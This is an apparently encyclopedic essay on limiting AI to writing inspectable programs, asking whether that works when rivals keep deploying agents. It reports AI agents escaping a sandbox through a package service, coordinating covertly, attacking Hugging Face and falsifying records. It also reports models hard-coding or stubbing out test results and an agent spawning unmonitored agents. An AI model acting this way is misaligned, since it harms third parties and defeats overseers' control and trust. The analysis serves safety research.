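# Restricting AI to building software: whether it can work if others do not do the same

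## The proposal to let AI write programs and do nothing else

Restricting AI to building software is a proposal from AI safety research. The most capable AI systems would write computer programs, which people would inspect and then run. The AI systems would never act in the world themselves, for example by sending emails, placing orders or operating machines. People would still get a good deal of what very capable AI can offer, but as ordinary software that they can read, test and switch off. The proposal still requires a very capable AI system to write the programs, and a developer that follows it cannot control how its competitors use their own systems.

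The *builder model* is the general AI model that writes the software. Today this would be a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on huge amounts of text and code. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the network, the *model weights*, until the outputs are good. The weights are stored in files, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model under any rules they like. A *narrow tool* is a program that the builder model writes for one kind of task, such as drawing up a train timetable, and that people inspect before they run it. An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions with little human direction. Agents are now common. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), a thesis on proving software correct, contrasts the chat-only models of a few years ago with today's models, which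 developers run as agents that write code, use the web and execute actions on computers.

Under *the restriction*, a builder model may only produce narrow tools, and nobody may deploy it as an agent. *Unilateral adoption* means that one developer follows the restriction while others remain free to deploy agents. *Universal restraint* means that everyone able to build or run a builder model follows the restriction.

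### A readable program between the network and the answer

Joar Skalse, a computer scientist and former member of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published an early statement of the idea on 2 July 2023 in a short post, *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code*. Skalse starts from the difference between trusting an answer and trusting its source. A reader who can follow a mathematical proof need not trust the mathematician, but someone judging a chess move must either trust the player or be good at chess. Skalse likens checkable answers such as proofs to problems in the complexity class NP, whose solutions are quick to check even when they are slow to find. Much of what people want from AI in engineering, business or politics is like the chess move, and automation saves little work if a person has to verify every step.

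In the usual arrangement, an answer comes about like this:

training → neural network → output

A user who cannot check the output has to trust the network. That trust can come from looking inside the network, or from confidence in the training that produced it, and Skalse regards both as hard to get. The post therefore adds a stage:

training → neural network → readable program → output

The network writes a program that picks the chess move, instead of picking the move itself, and people read the program. If they find the program sound, they can trust the move even if they don't trust the network and can't judge the move themselves.

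Skalse's main example is medical advice. Suppose a developer wants a system that never recommends homeopathy. Fine-tuning an LLM on human feedback and then hiring people to try to trick it will make such a recommendation unlikely. The developer still can't be very sure, because testers cannot try every input or tell what all the numbers in the network are doing. The alternative is to have the LLM write an expert system, a program that reaches its conclusions by explicit rules. Imagine two thousand rules of the form "given these symptoms and test results, recommend that treatment". Unlike a neural network, this program contains a list of everything it can recommend, because every recommendation is at the end of a rule. A reviewer can search that list for homeopathic remedies and, if there are none, know that the program will never recommend one, however oddly a patient describes the complaint.

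The reviewer has established only that the program will never give one particular kind of bad advice. It still takes a doctor or a clinical trial to determine whether the dose in rule 1,312 is right.

Skalse does not know whether a readable program could do the job of a chief executive, but argues that if no such program exists, nobody will ever fully interpret a neural network that does the job either, since a full interpretation would amount to a readable program. That seems right as a comparison between two research programmes, but it is less help to a developer whose rivals are selling an agent that does the job even though nobody understands it.

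Two exchanges under the post matter more for who adopts the restriction. One commenter objected that only an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human abilities, could write such programs. Skalse agreed, but replied that the proposal was always meant to get trustworthy systems out of an AGI, not to avoid building one. The builder model would therefore still exist, with all its abilities. Another commenter asked how anybody could know that the builder was safe. Skalse answered that in theory nobody has to know, as long as people can verify what it writes. In practice, the developer must at least be able to get it to write code without backdoors (hidden ways in for an attacker) that reviewers would miss. Skalse expects this to be much easier than making an autonomous agent safe, because writing software is a short-sighted task that requires no lasting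 goals.

### The Constructability plan

In *Constructability* (2024), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Épiphanie Gédéon turned a similar idea into a laboratory procedure. They work at the Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety organisation, and first published the post on 27 April 2024 as *From Deep Learning to Constructability*. They worry that a powerful autonomous agent, once loose, might replace humanity even if its makers understood its internal workings well. They see three responses: build no autonomous AGI, keep one in a laboratory and align it with human aims, or, as they propose, keep a minimal one in a laboratory and use it only to produce safe artifacts.

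The proposal starts with a coder model that is no stronger than the job requires. Segerie and Gédéon compare it to a translator that turns a description of a software problem into a proposed fix. They want it to be about as good as a very good human programmer, but not as good as the best, and to work at enormous scale. They also mention a superhuman coder in a figure caption in the same post, so this limit is not firm. Deep learning is the only known way to make such a model, and nobody can guarantee that the result is safe. The laboratory would therefore confine the coder using methods from AI control, which is research on getting useful work out of a model that may be working against its operators.

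The coder then builds a program piece by piece. It submits each change as a pull request, the standard way to propose edits to shared code, and reviewers read the altered lines before accepting or rejecting them. Ordinary training instead changes a network's weights in millions of small steps that no person can read. If a program built this way to score job applicants has started to mark down women, a reviewer can find and delete the lines responsible without retraining. Reviewers can also check the version history to see when those lines were added and why.

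People then audit the code with help from other LLMs, since it may be too long for any team to read unaided. Every part comes with tests. Segerie and Gédéon take as their example SQLite, a widely used database program whose developers, by their count, wrote 590 lines of tests for each line of code. They would have LLMs write such tests, then train other models to look for gaps in them. Software that controls a physical machine would also be tested in simulation. A dishwashing robot would make its early mistakes in a simulated kitchen, and people would audit it again before it worked in a real one.

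The laboratory releases only the audited program, not the AI that wrote it. Segerie and Gédéon contrast this with Voyager, an LLM system that writes itself new functions as it plays the video game Minecraft. In their plan, reviewers validate the whole codebase and remove dangerous skills (their example is "Combat humans") before anyone runs the program, and the program learns nothing further after release.

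The restriction is tighter than this plan in one respect, because it would permit only narrow tools and so rule out the plan's more ambitious products. Segerie and Gédéon hope for many specialised programs that people can combine, and some of the combinations, such as a household robot, would act in the world. They even refer to plainly coded AGIs in the subtitle of their post.

They rate their argument for safety as somewhat weaker than their argument for feasibility. They acknowledge that readable code will not stop a bad actor from using a powerful program if the code leaks, and that the method might speed up AI development in general if it works very well. They also assume, as a working hypothesis, that the coder is not deeply deceptive. Feasibility is disputed too, and a sympathetic commenter on the prototype's page at Manifund, a funding site, thought failure was the most likely outcome.

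Constructability calls for a multinational agreement that requires all powerful AIs to stay boxed in laboratories. Without it, each laboratory would have to refrain from using its best models directly, which the proposal says "seems very unstable", and it did not describe the world as heading that way in 2024. It argues that coordination is necessary with or without this plan. That is a fair reply to anyone who holds the problem against this plan in particular, but it also means that the plan was designed for a world where every laboratory holds back, and the proposal says little about a single laboratory that does so first.

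*Provably safe systems* (2023), by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, makes a similar proposal but relies on hardware to make everyone comply. AI would write proof-carrying code, meaning programs that come with a mathematical proof that they behave well, and a global industry standard would lead to hardware that runs only such code. If every relevant chip in the world met that standard, the restriction would not depend on any developer's willingness to hold back.

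A milder version has reached the software industry. In a talk written up in AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026), the computer scientist Erik Meijer begins with a file that disappeared while he was working with a coding agent. He proposes that the model first produce an inspectable program with checkable proofs, so that its proposed actions have no real effects until they have been checked. Meijer's model is still an agent because it acts through its programs, whereas the restriction would limit it to handing them over.

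### What has to be true

For a single developer that adopts the restriction while others do not, the case for expecting a safer world rests on five premises.

1. The developer can keep the builder model from acting. It writes programs and does nothing else, even when an employee or a customer would find it convenient to let it do more.
2. People can check the tools well enough to catch dangerous behaviour, including behaviour that the builder model has hidden.
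3. The tools are useful enough that the developer and its customers do not go back to agents.
4. The builder model does not reach unrestrained actors in time. They might steal the weights, train a copy on the model's outputs or build an equal of their own.
5. The tools reduce the harm that those actors can do, for example by finding and repairing weaknesses in software before an attacker's agents exploit them.

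The words "in time" connect the last two premises. The *lead time* is the period between when the first builder model reaches a given ability and when an unrestrained actor has an equally able model. The protective tools have to be written, checked and installed within that period. A lead time of twelve months is too short for a hospital network that takes eighteen months to install an update.

A good deal of technical work supports Premise 2, some of it newer than the two founding posts. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification on every possible input, and having a small, well-understood program check the proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* points out that software with such proofs already ships in cryptography, operating-system kernels and compilers. The old obstacle was the labour of writing proofs by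 hand, which required specialists. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) describes an AI agent that generates machine-checked proofs for C programs, including Linux kernel modules, without human effort.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes AI agents that built verified checkers for the answers of automated solvers, which are programs that decide whether a set of logical constraints can hold together. One of these checkers ran as fast as the fastest unverified equivalent. The paper also warns that agents can just as easily produce convincing evidence for software that is wrong. It therefore proposes trusting no agent, solver or translation by default and protecting the specifications. People still have to trust the proof-checking kernels, the compilers, a few parsers and the specifications, and the paper now directs human attention to the specifications.

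As a result, the inspector mostly reads the specification instead of the code, to check that it covers what people need. "Never recommends a homeopathic remedy" passes this check easily, but "gives this patient good advice" fails because nobody knows how to specify it in full. Segerie and Gédéon have a related worry that proofs hold only for a model of reality, which has to be extremely close to the real thing. They prefer legible code, which they think is orders of magnitude easier to produce than proven code.

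However, legible code is a weaker defence against a builder that is trying to cheat. Entrants in the Underhanded C Contest, a programming competition, wrote short programs that looked innocent but did something malicious. In a good entry, the flaw could pass for an honest mistake even if a reviewer spotted it. So reading alone works best if the builder is not an adversary, which is roughly what both founding posts assume. Premise 2 looks strong for tools whose dangerous behaviour a short specification can rule out, and doubtful for the rest. The best support for premise 2 comes from the two recent papers, but both got their results from models running as agents, which is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of premise 1.

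### Three standards of success

People who disagree about whether the restriction "works" may be applying different tests. The mildest is that the adopter causes no catastrophe. A stricter one is that the total risk of catastrophe from all sources falls. The strictest is that nobody's agents cause a catastrophe.

| Premise | The adopter causes no catastrophe | Total risk falls | Nobody's agents cause a catastrophe |
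|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The builder does not act | Required | Required in part | Required |
| 2. People can check the tools | Required | Required in part | Required |
| 3. The tools are useful enough | Only so that the adopter keeps to the rule | Required if customers would otherwise move to rivals' agents | Required |
| 4. The builder does not reach others in time | Not required, unless theft counts as the adopter's doing | Depends on what the adopter would have done otherwise | Required |
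| 5. The tools reduce others' harm | Not required | Helpful, and required if others' risk rises too far | Required in full once others have an equal model |

The mildest standard requires only that the adopter's own products cause no disaster. The adopter can meet it by keeping the AI that writes the programs confined and making sure the programs are sound, which is mostly an engineering problem. A developer could also meet this standard by closing down, which suggests that people want more from a safety policy. The standard is hard to apply if a thief copies the model's weights and runs them as an agent, because the adopter deployed nothing dangerous but did create the model that was stolen.

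For total risk, a little arithmetic helps. Let *a* be the probability that the adopter's systems cause a catastrophe over some period and *o* the probability that everyone else's do. If the two are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*).

With invented figures of 2 per cent for *a* and 10 per cent for *o*, the total is 11.8 per cent. If the restriction cuts *a*, the adopter's share, to 0.5 per cent and changes nothing else, the total falls to about 10.5 per cent, even if the tools protect nobody. But if customers who want more than tools move to rivals who deploy agents, and *o* rises to 12 per cent, the total becomes 12.4 per cent. That is worse than before, even though the adopter has kept to the restriction. With these figures, the restriction lowers the total as long as *o* stays below about 11.4 per cent. Protective tools help because they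 can reduce *o*.

By this standard, whether a leak counts against the restriction depends on what the developer would otherwise have done. If it would have trained the same model and sold it as an agent, the model could have been stolen anyway, so the restriction adds no new risk of theft. If it would not have built the model at all, every leaked copy counts against the restriction. Some advocates and critics may disagree because the advocates picture an agent company that reforms, while the critics picture a cautious laboratory that talks itself into building something dangerous.

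The strictest standard allows almost no risk. Even if the adopter's own risk drops to zero, the 10 per cent from everyone else remains. One developer could remove it only by keeping every model as capable as its builder model away from unrestrained actors indefinitely, or by spreading tools so good that no hostile or careless agent could do catastrophic harm. Universal restraint would make both unnecessary, because no unrestrained actors would remain. Segerie and Gédéon call for universal restraint through a treaty, and *Provably safe systems* calls for it through the chips.

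## Why a model that can build any software can also act as an agent

Premise 1 was that the developer can keep the builder model from acting. This is harder because, in current systems, writing software and acting in the world are nearly the same ability, so a developer can't easily train one and leave out the other. A small program that runs alongside the model turns a model that writes software into one that acts.

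An LLM takes in text and produces text. On its own it can't delete a file or send an email. To turn it into an agent, a developer adds a *harness*, an ordinary program that passes text back and forth between the model and a computer. Suppose a railway company wants to know why its timetable software crashes in leap years. The loop goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model the task and asks for a command.
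2. The model writes a command that runs the software's tests.
3. The computer runs the command. The harness adds the result (one test fails, on 29 February) to the text that the model has received so far.
4. The model takes in the longer text and writes the next command, perhaps an edit to the date code, and the harness returns to step 3.

The loop stops when the model writes that it has finished or when the loop reaches a limit on time or money. The model's weights stay the same throughout. If the computer has an internet connection and the task is to buy replacement track, the same model in the same harness will place orders, because a command that places an order is also code. A simple harness takes perhaps a page of code, so a model that can write any software can write one.

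### How engineers already build large software

Bun is a toolkit for running programs written in JavaScript, and people download its command-line program more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig and wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory mistakes behind Bun's crashes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that a small team would have needed a full year to port the 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. He did it in 11 days in May 2026 with Claude, Anthropic's model, running in about 50 "dynamic workflows", loops in which many copies of the model write, review and repair code. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he is describing his employer's product.

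The work began with about three hours of discussion between Sumner and Claude, which Claude wrote up as a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. After a trial on three files, the workflows went through all 1,448. For each file, one copy of the model wrote the translation, two looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. At its peak this produced about 1,300 lines a minute, though none of the code worked yet. The compiler then reported some 16,000 errors, which 64 copies divided among themselves. The work then moved on to the tests, and two days after the first run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

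Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the workflows and reading their output. When something went wrong, Sumner had Claude change the loop instead of correcting the code by hand. Sumner relied on a test suite with a million assertions and on reviews by other copies of Claude for confidence in the more than a million added lines.

On a strict reading, the restriction would forbid all this, because the copies ran commands and reacted to the results day and night. A compliant builder model would have handed over 1,448 files and stopped. Someone would then have had to compile them and bring back the 16,000 errors, which would take about 267 hours at a minute per error. A person could instead paste in the whole list at once, but the same loop would still be running, with the person doing the harness's job more slowly.

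The programmer Simon Willison (2026) called the port a sophisticated piece of "agentic engineering". He later looked inside a copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found signs that it was running on the new version of Bun. An inspector would have no reason to hold Bun back for being an agent, since it is an ordinary JavaScript toolkit, but it still became part of one.

### Whether writing software needs lasting goals

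Skalse considers writing software a short-sighted task, and says in the comments on *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code* that the model doing the writing could therefore be much more like a tool than the system it produces.

The Bun port partly supports this claim. Each copy of Claude had a file to translate or a batch of errors to fix, and none worked on the project for the full 11 days. The translation guide, the error lists, the tests and Sumner provided the continuity, and the many short tasks added up to a year's work. But this also makes the claim less reassuring, because someone who can assemble an 11-day project from short tasks can assemble a long-running agent the same way. A model with no lasting goals of its own will still work toward a goal that somebody writes into the harness.

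In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that customers will prefer agents to *tool AIs*, meaning systems that only answer questions and leave all action to people. Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent. An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer, so it should perform at least as well as a tool AI, and better where action helps, provided that it has enough data to learn when to stop acting.

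Gwern then lists the levels at which a system does better if it can choose. A network can concentrate on some parts of its input, or spend longer on hard cases. In training, it can pick the examples it will learn most from. Other networks can design its architecture, and at the outermost level it can run experiments and learn from the results. AlphaGo, the Go program, reached professional strength by learning to predict the moves in human games, but became superhuman only by playing against itself. Gwern admits that such a system is harder to build and can need far more computing power, but expects its advantage to grow as tasks get harder.

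Much of that list involves choice only in a weak sense. When a network gives one word more weight than another, nothing changes outside the computer. Compilers also make thousands of choices, and nobody worries about what they will do next. A developer could accept every internal item on the list and still refuse the outermost one. Unfortunately, a builder model needs that one most, because many bugs are hard to find by reading code, and a model that runs its code and sees the error messages has information that a model that cannot run its code lacks. In the first phase of the Bun port, Sumner barred the copies from running the compiler, and their code did not work until they could use the errors and failing tests to fix it. This isn't a clean comparison, since the files had to fit together before any of them could run, but it is what we would expect if Gwern's argument is right.

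*Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that engineers cannot get a docile tool just by wanting one, because training rewards whatever succeeds, including cheating that goes unnoticed. The supplement quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model that sometimes passed coding tests by returning the expected values instead of solving the problem. Users reported that the model hid these hard-coded answers in other files. Claude did something milder during the Bun port. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, it began replacing the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, until Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions.

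These failures occurred in writing software, the one job the restriction leaves to the model, so they count against the idea that a builder does only what people ask. They are weaker evidence of lasting goals, because the cheating doesn't continue beyond the task. The supplement also argues that longer tasks demand more initiative and that developers are deliberately training models for them, which bears more directly on Skalse's claim. Splitting the work into short pieces, as Sumner did, is one way to avoid long tasks, but someone has to do the splitting, and Claude did much of it in the Bun port.

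The short post *Tools want to become agents* describes another route. If someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available, and the AI is one of those resources, the best plan may be to let it act. Something similar could happen if a shop asks a builder model for a program to handle customer complaints. Forty lines of code that send each complaint to the builder model and carry out its response might work much better than ten thousand lines of rules. Inspectors can catch this because a call to an outside model is easy to find in readable code, but they then have to reject the version that works better.

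### Building the limit into training

If the same model can build software and act as an agent, the developer has to find a way to stop it from acting. The developer can try to train a model that can only write code, keep the model in a sealed environment and let only code out, or rely on company policy, contracts or law.

A limit set in training has a great advantage over the others because it goes wherever the weights go. A thief who puts the model in a new harness does not give it an ability it never learned. But it is difficult to decide what to leave out of the training. A model that can write only code can still write commands, because commands are code. It also needs to know about freight to write freight software, and about medicine to write medical software. If a developer removed enough to make the model useless as an agent, it is hard to see how it could still build software in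 general. A model that could only write timetable rules in a special-purpose language might be safe in anyone's hands, but it could not write a medical expert system. The developer could instead train a general model to refuse to act as an agent, but whoever holds the weights can retrain it to comply.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues have a more ambitious plan for a capable model that isn't an agent, which they call Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's intelligence, how far it pursues goals, and its *affordances*, the range of actions open to it. Someone with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be very intelligent but has no affordances. Sealing a model's interface reduces only its affordances, while Scientist AI is also supposed to have no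 goals to pursue.

The design combines a *world model*, which generates theories that would explain the data, with an *inference machine*, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The developers fix the training objective in advance and keep it independent of anything the system does in the world, so training never rewards the system for changing anything. Predictions can still have effects, as when an election forecast sways voters, so operators can ask for the forecast in an imagined world where the AI doesn't exist. Bengio and colleagues want scientists to use the system to form hypotheses and design experiments, and developers to use it to check the actions that other AI systems propose.

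This is a research plan, and its firm guarantees hold only in the limit as computing power increases. Even if it works perfectly, a bad actor could still turn the result into an agent, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, by asking what to do to achieve some goal, doing it, feeding back what happened and asking again. This is the same loop as in the railway example, with advice in place of commands. They propose to counter this with technical guardrails derived from Scientist AI itself, security around its use, and law. Someone who has the weights and suitable computers can leave out the guardrails and is already past the security, so only the law remains. A stolen Scientist AI would probably still be better than a stolen agent, since it should have no hidden aims of its own, only those the thief gave it.

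### Sealing the interface

The simplest sealed interface has no loop. The model writes a program to a file, and nothing runs until people have read and approved it. The seal is still imperfect because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, an AI in a closed computer can still have effects through the people who operate it. But this interface would at least stop a model from issuing its own commands.

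Few developers would want to build large software that way. Most would instead let the model compile and test its code in a *sandbox*, an isolated computer where mistakes should do no harm. But a sandbox can fail badly, as OpenAI found in July 2026.

OpenAI was using a test set called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. The agents ran in sandboxes and had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. Most of the trouble came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The agents had no permission to use the internet or contact one another, but they could fetch software packages from an internal service.

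According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents turned that service into a message board and reached the internet through it. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers and three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion.

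Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, two researchers from the AI testing organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the agents took no part, but of the 533 active on the board once the attack was under way, more than 90 per cent joined quickly.

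Many of these agents had tasks that could not be solved. OpenAI found that its models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags by cheating. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the scorer. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the effort gained them nothing. Some agents refused, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly infrastructure hacking" and that it should not take part.

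Both accounts have limits. OpenAI was investigating itself. The outside researchers concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not set out to confirm OpenAI's report. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they say that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

The incident did not test the restriction, because OpenAI was running these models as agents. It had also asked them to attack software and had reduced their safeguards to see what they could do. A model that can only write to a file has no package service to misuse, so the incident does not prove that such a model would escape.

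This case is much better evidence about the looser arrangement that developers would probably choose. A builder model in a sandbox needs a compiler, tests and, usually, other people's software packages, and here the model got out through the package service. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand. A more careful developer could put the packages on read-only storage and give every run its own copy, and OpenAI says it is now building more isolated sandboxes. These measures should help, but they give up some of the convenience that led people to connect the service.

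Misbehaviour also occurred in a software-building task, not only in the hacking tasks. During its investigation, OpenAI found that an agent in training, assigned to recreate a software package, had accessed the original through a weakness in its testing interface, copied it and received a high reward. Impossible assignments and broken tests are also common in ordinary programming, so a builder model would often meet the conditions that set off the worst behaviour.

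The message board also makes Skalse's point about short-sighted work less reassuring. OpenAI says unauthorised communication often began when an agent left a note in an outside system as a form of memory and other agents found it. In the Bun port, Sumner supplied shared documents so that short tasks would add up to a long project, but the agents at OpenAI made their own, and many ended up working for the group instead of on their assigned tasks.

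Records of how the builder had worked could also mislead inspectors. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. All the falsification they saw was small, and the reasoning they read was about fooling the automated scorer, never people. It is still a good reason to inspect the finished program closely and put less weight on the records.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and standing instructions that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. This suggests that a developer that keeps control of its model can greatly reduce this behavior with measures at the interface. But the harness and instructions are not part of the weights, so somebody who copies only the weights gets the model without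 them.

### Leaving it to rules

Rules are the easiest way to impose the restriction. A company policy can forbid staff to run the builder model as an agent, and a contract can forbid customers to do so. Neither binds someone who steals the model or a rival that has its own. A law can bind both, at least in the country that passes it, but the authorities would have to find out that somebody had connected a model to a page of code on a private computer. Of the three, only law lets the developer's society restrict the use of a general builder model after someone else has the weights, and it works only against people the state can find and punish.

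The restriction forbids anyone to *deploy* a builder model as an agent, but OpenAI had not deployed the model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion in July. OpenAI was evaluating it internally, without some of the safeguards on its public products. A rule that applies only after release would have allowed the intrusion, so the restriction has to cover training and testing too.

To know how much damage its builder model could do in someone else's harness, the developer has to run the model as an agent. Making an exception for such tests would recreate the situation in which OpenAI's agents got out, but without them the developer cannot tell how much harm the weights could do if they were stolen.

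## How a builder model reaches developers who do not hold back

The measures a developer uses to stop its builder model from acting apply only to its own copy. Premise 4 was that no equally capable model reaches unrestrained actors before the protective tools are in place. Those actors can get such a model, or access to one, in four ways.

| Route | What the recipient gets | Can the developer end it? |
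|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | The complete model, to run or retrain under any rules | No |
| Unauthorised use | The developer's own copy, for as long as access lasts | Yes, once it finds out |
| Distillation | A different model with part of the ability | It can stop further copying, but cannot recall the new model |
| Independent development | A model of the recipient's own, perhaps just as capable | No |

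An intelligence service that steals the model's weights can still use them ten years later. Someone who logs in with a contractor's password loses access to the model when the developer cancels the password, but keeps anything the model has produced.

### Theft of the weights

A thief needs computers to run a stolen model but avoids most of the cost of making one. Protothema, a Greek news site, says making one takes billions of dollars, specialist staff and vast computing infrastructure.

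Anthropic sells its model Fable 5 to the public but offers Mythos 5 only to invited organisations, because of that model's skill at attacking software. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's own risk assessment, the two models have identical weights. Fable 5 comes with broader classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous requests. Anyone who stole its weights could run them without those filters, and would therefore have the restricted model as well.

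In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND proposed five security levels for AI developers. Each level corresponds to the strongest kind of attacker that the developer could probably keep out:

1. amateurs
2. professional hackers who take opportunities as they find them
3. cybercrime syndicates and insiders
4. the standard operations of leading state hacking organisations
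5. the top-priority operations of the most capable states

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that the newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not independently verify the report. According to The Free Press Journal (2026), Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that neither fully reaches level three and that keeping China out would take much more.

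According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic had already conceded in August that it did not design its protections to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that use previously unknown software flaws. It designed them to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, and says that no leading developer has reached the higher standard. This admission is better evidence than the leaked ratings, since a company has little reason to understate its own security. The exception for sophisticated insiders would also fit a rating slightly below three, because RAND expects a developer at level three to cope with insiders.

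Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights, including requirements that two people approve access and that staff use hardware security keys. Another limits how fast data can leave the network, which helps because weights are very large files. If a model's weights filled one terabyte and the network let out one megabyte per second, copying them would take more than eleven days, and somebody might notice. The public version of the report leaves out caveats on six of the ten controls and does not identify which six, so outsiders can't judge how well the controls work together.

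Insiders now include AI systems. According to ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with permission checks switched off, and Anthropic's automated monitoring covered none of them. The company found out only because one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes this agent was trying to delete its own jobs and made a mistake, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Nothing suggests that it was trying to steal the weights, but an agent that was trying to do so would probably have drawn less attention.

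Better security is possible but slows research. Rosen recommends isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and restricting what employees can see. A company that fears losing its lead has a reason to delay all three measures, even though it could quickly lose that lead through weak security.

### Unauthorised use of the developer's copy

Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported one such case on 21 April. A handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the Mythos line, on the day Anthropic announced a limited release. Anthropic believed the model could enable dangerous cyberattacks and was offering it to selected organisations for defensive work through its Project Glasswing programme.

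The attack was not very sophisticated. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that one member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group combined that member's credentials with information from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training start-up, and worked out where the model was. Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration. The group had reportedly avoided offensive tasks to escape notice. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and had no indication that the activity had gone further.

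In its August report, the company gave a fuller account of what was probably the same April incident, although some details differ. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. They had access for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks they could reach Mythos Preview without the usual filters on biological weapons. Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. It says that nobody took model weights or reached customer data.

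So the developer could end the access quickly once it knew, but finding out took weeks and a stranger's help. Users who wanted to do lasting harm could have done it in two weeks. For example, someone who uses a model to find a flaw in a bank's software still knows about the flaw after the access key stops working.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, a security executive, who thought a leak of this kind was bound to happen because thousands of people at the invited companies probably had access. He also said that if a random online forum had got in, China already had too, but this was a guess and he offered no evidence for it.

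Even a model that is closed to customers has many users, because its developer pays large numbers of people to try it and rate its answers as part of training and testing. Between May 2025 and April 2026, outside vendors supplied and vetted roughly 50,000 of these people for Anthropic. During that time, Anthropic mistakenly left its biological filters off for all of this work, about 133 million exchanges. Its later review found no clearly concerning misuse, but The Next Web reports that Anthropic acknowledges a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors. The developer of a builder model would also need people to rate the model's programs, long before it released any tools.

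### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a large number of tasks to a stronger model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic uses the term "illicit distillation" for covert copying on an industrial scale, usually through fake accounts.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company has disrupted such campaigns by seven Chinese developers since February, and gives totals for five of them. The totals cover periods of different lengths, so daily averages are easier to compare. The averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume that their campaigns ran for the full three months.

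| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

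The other two used middlemen. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company.

These numbers are large by Anthropic's standard. For its risk report, the company counted a distillation attack as successful if it collected roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and produced a real improvement on high-risk tests. Xiaomi's total, the smallest in the table, is forty times that threshold, though the comparison is loose because one transcript can hold many exchanges.

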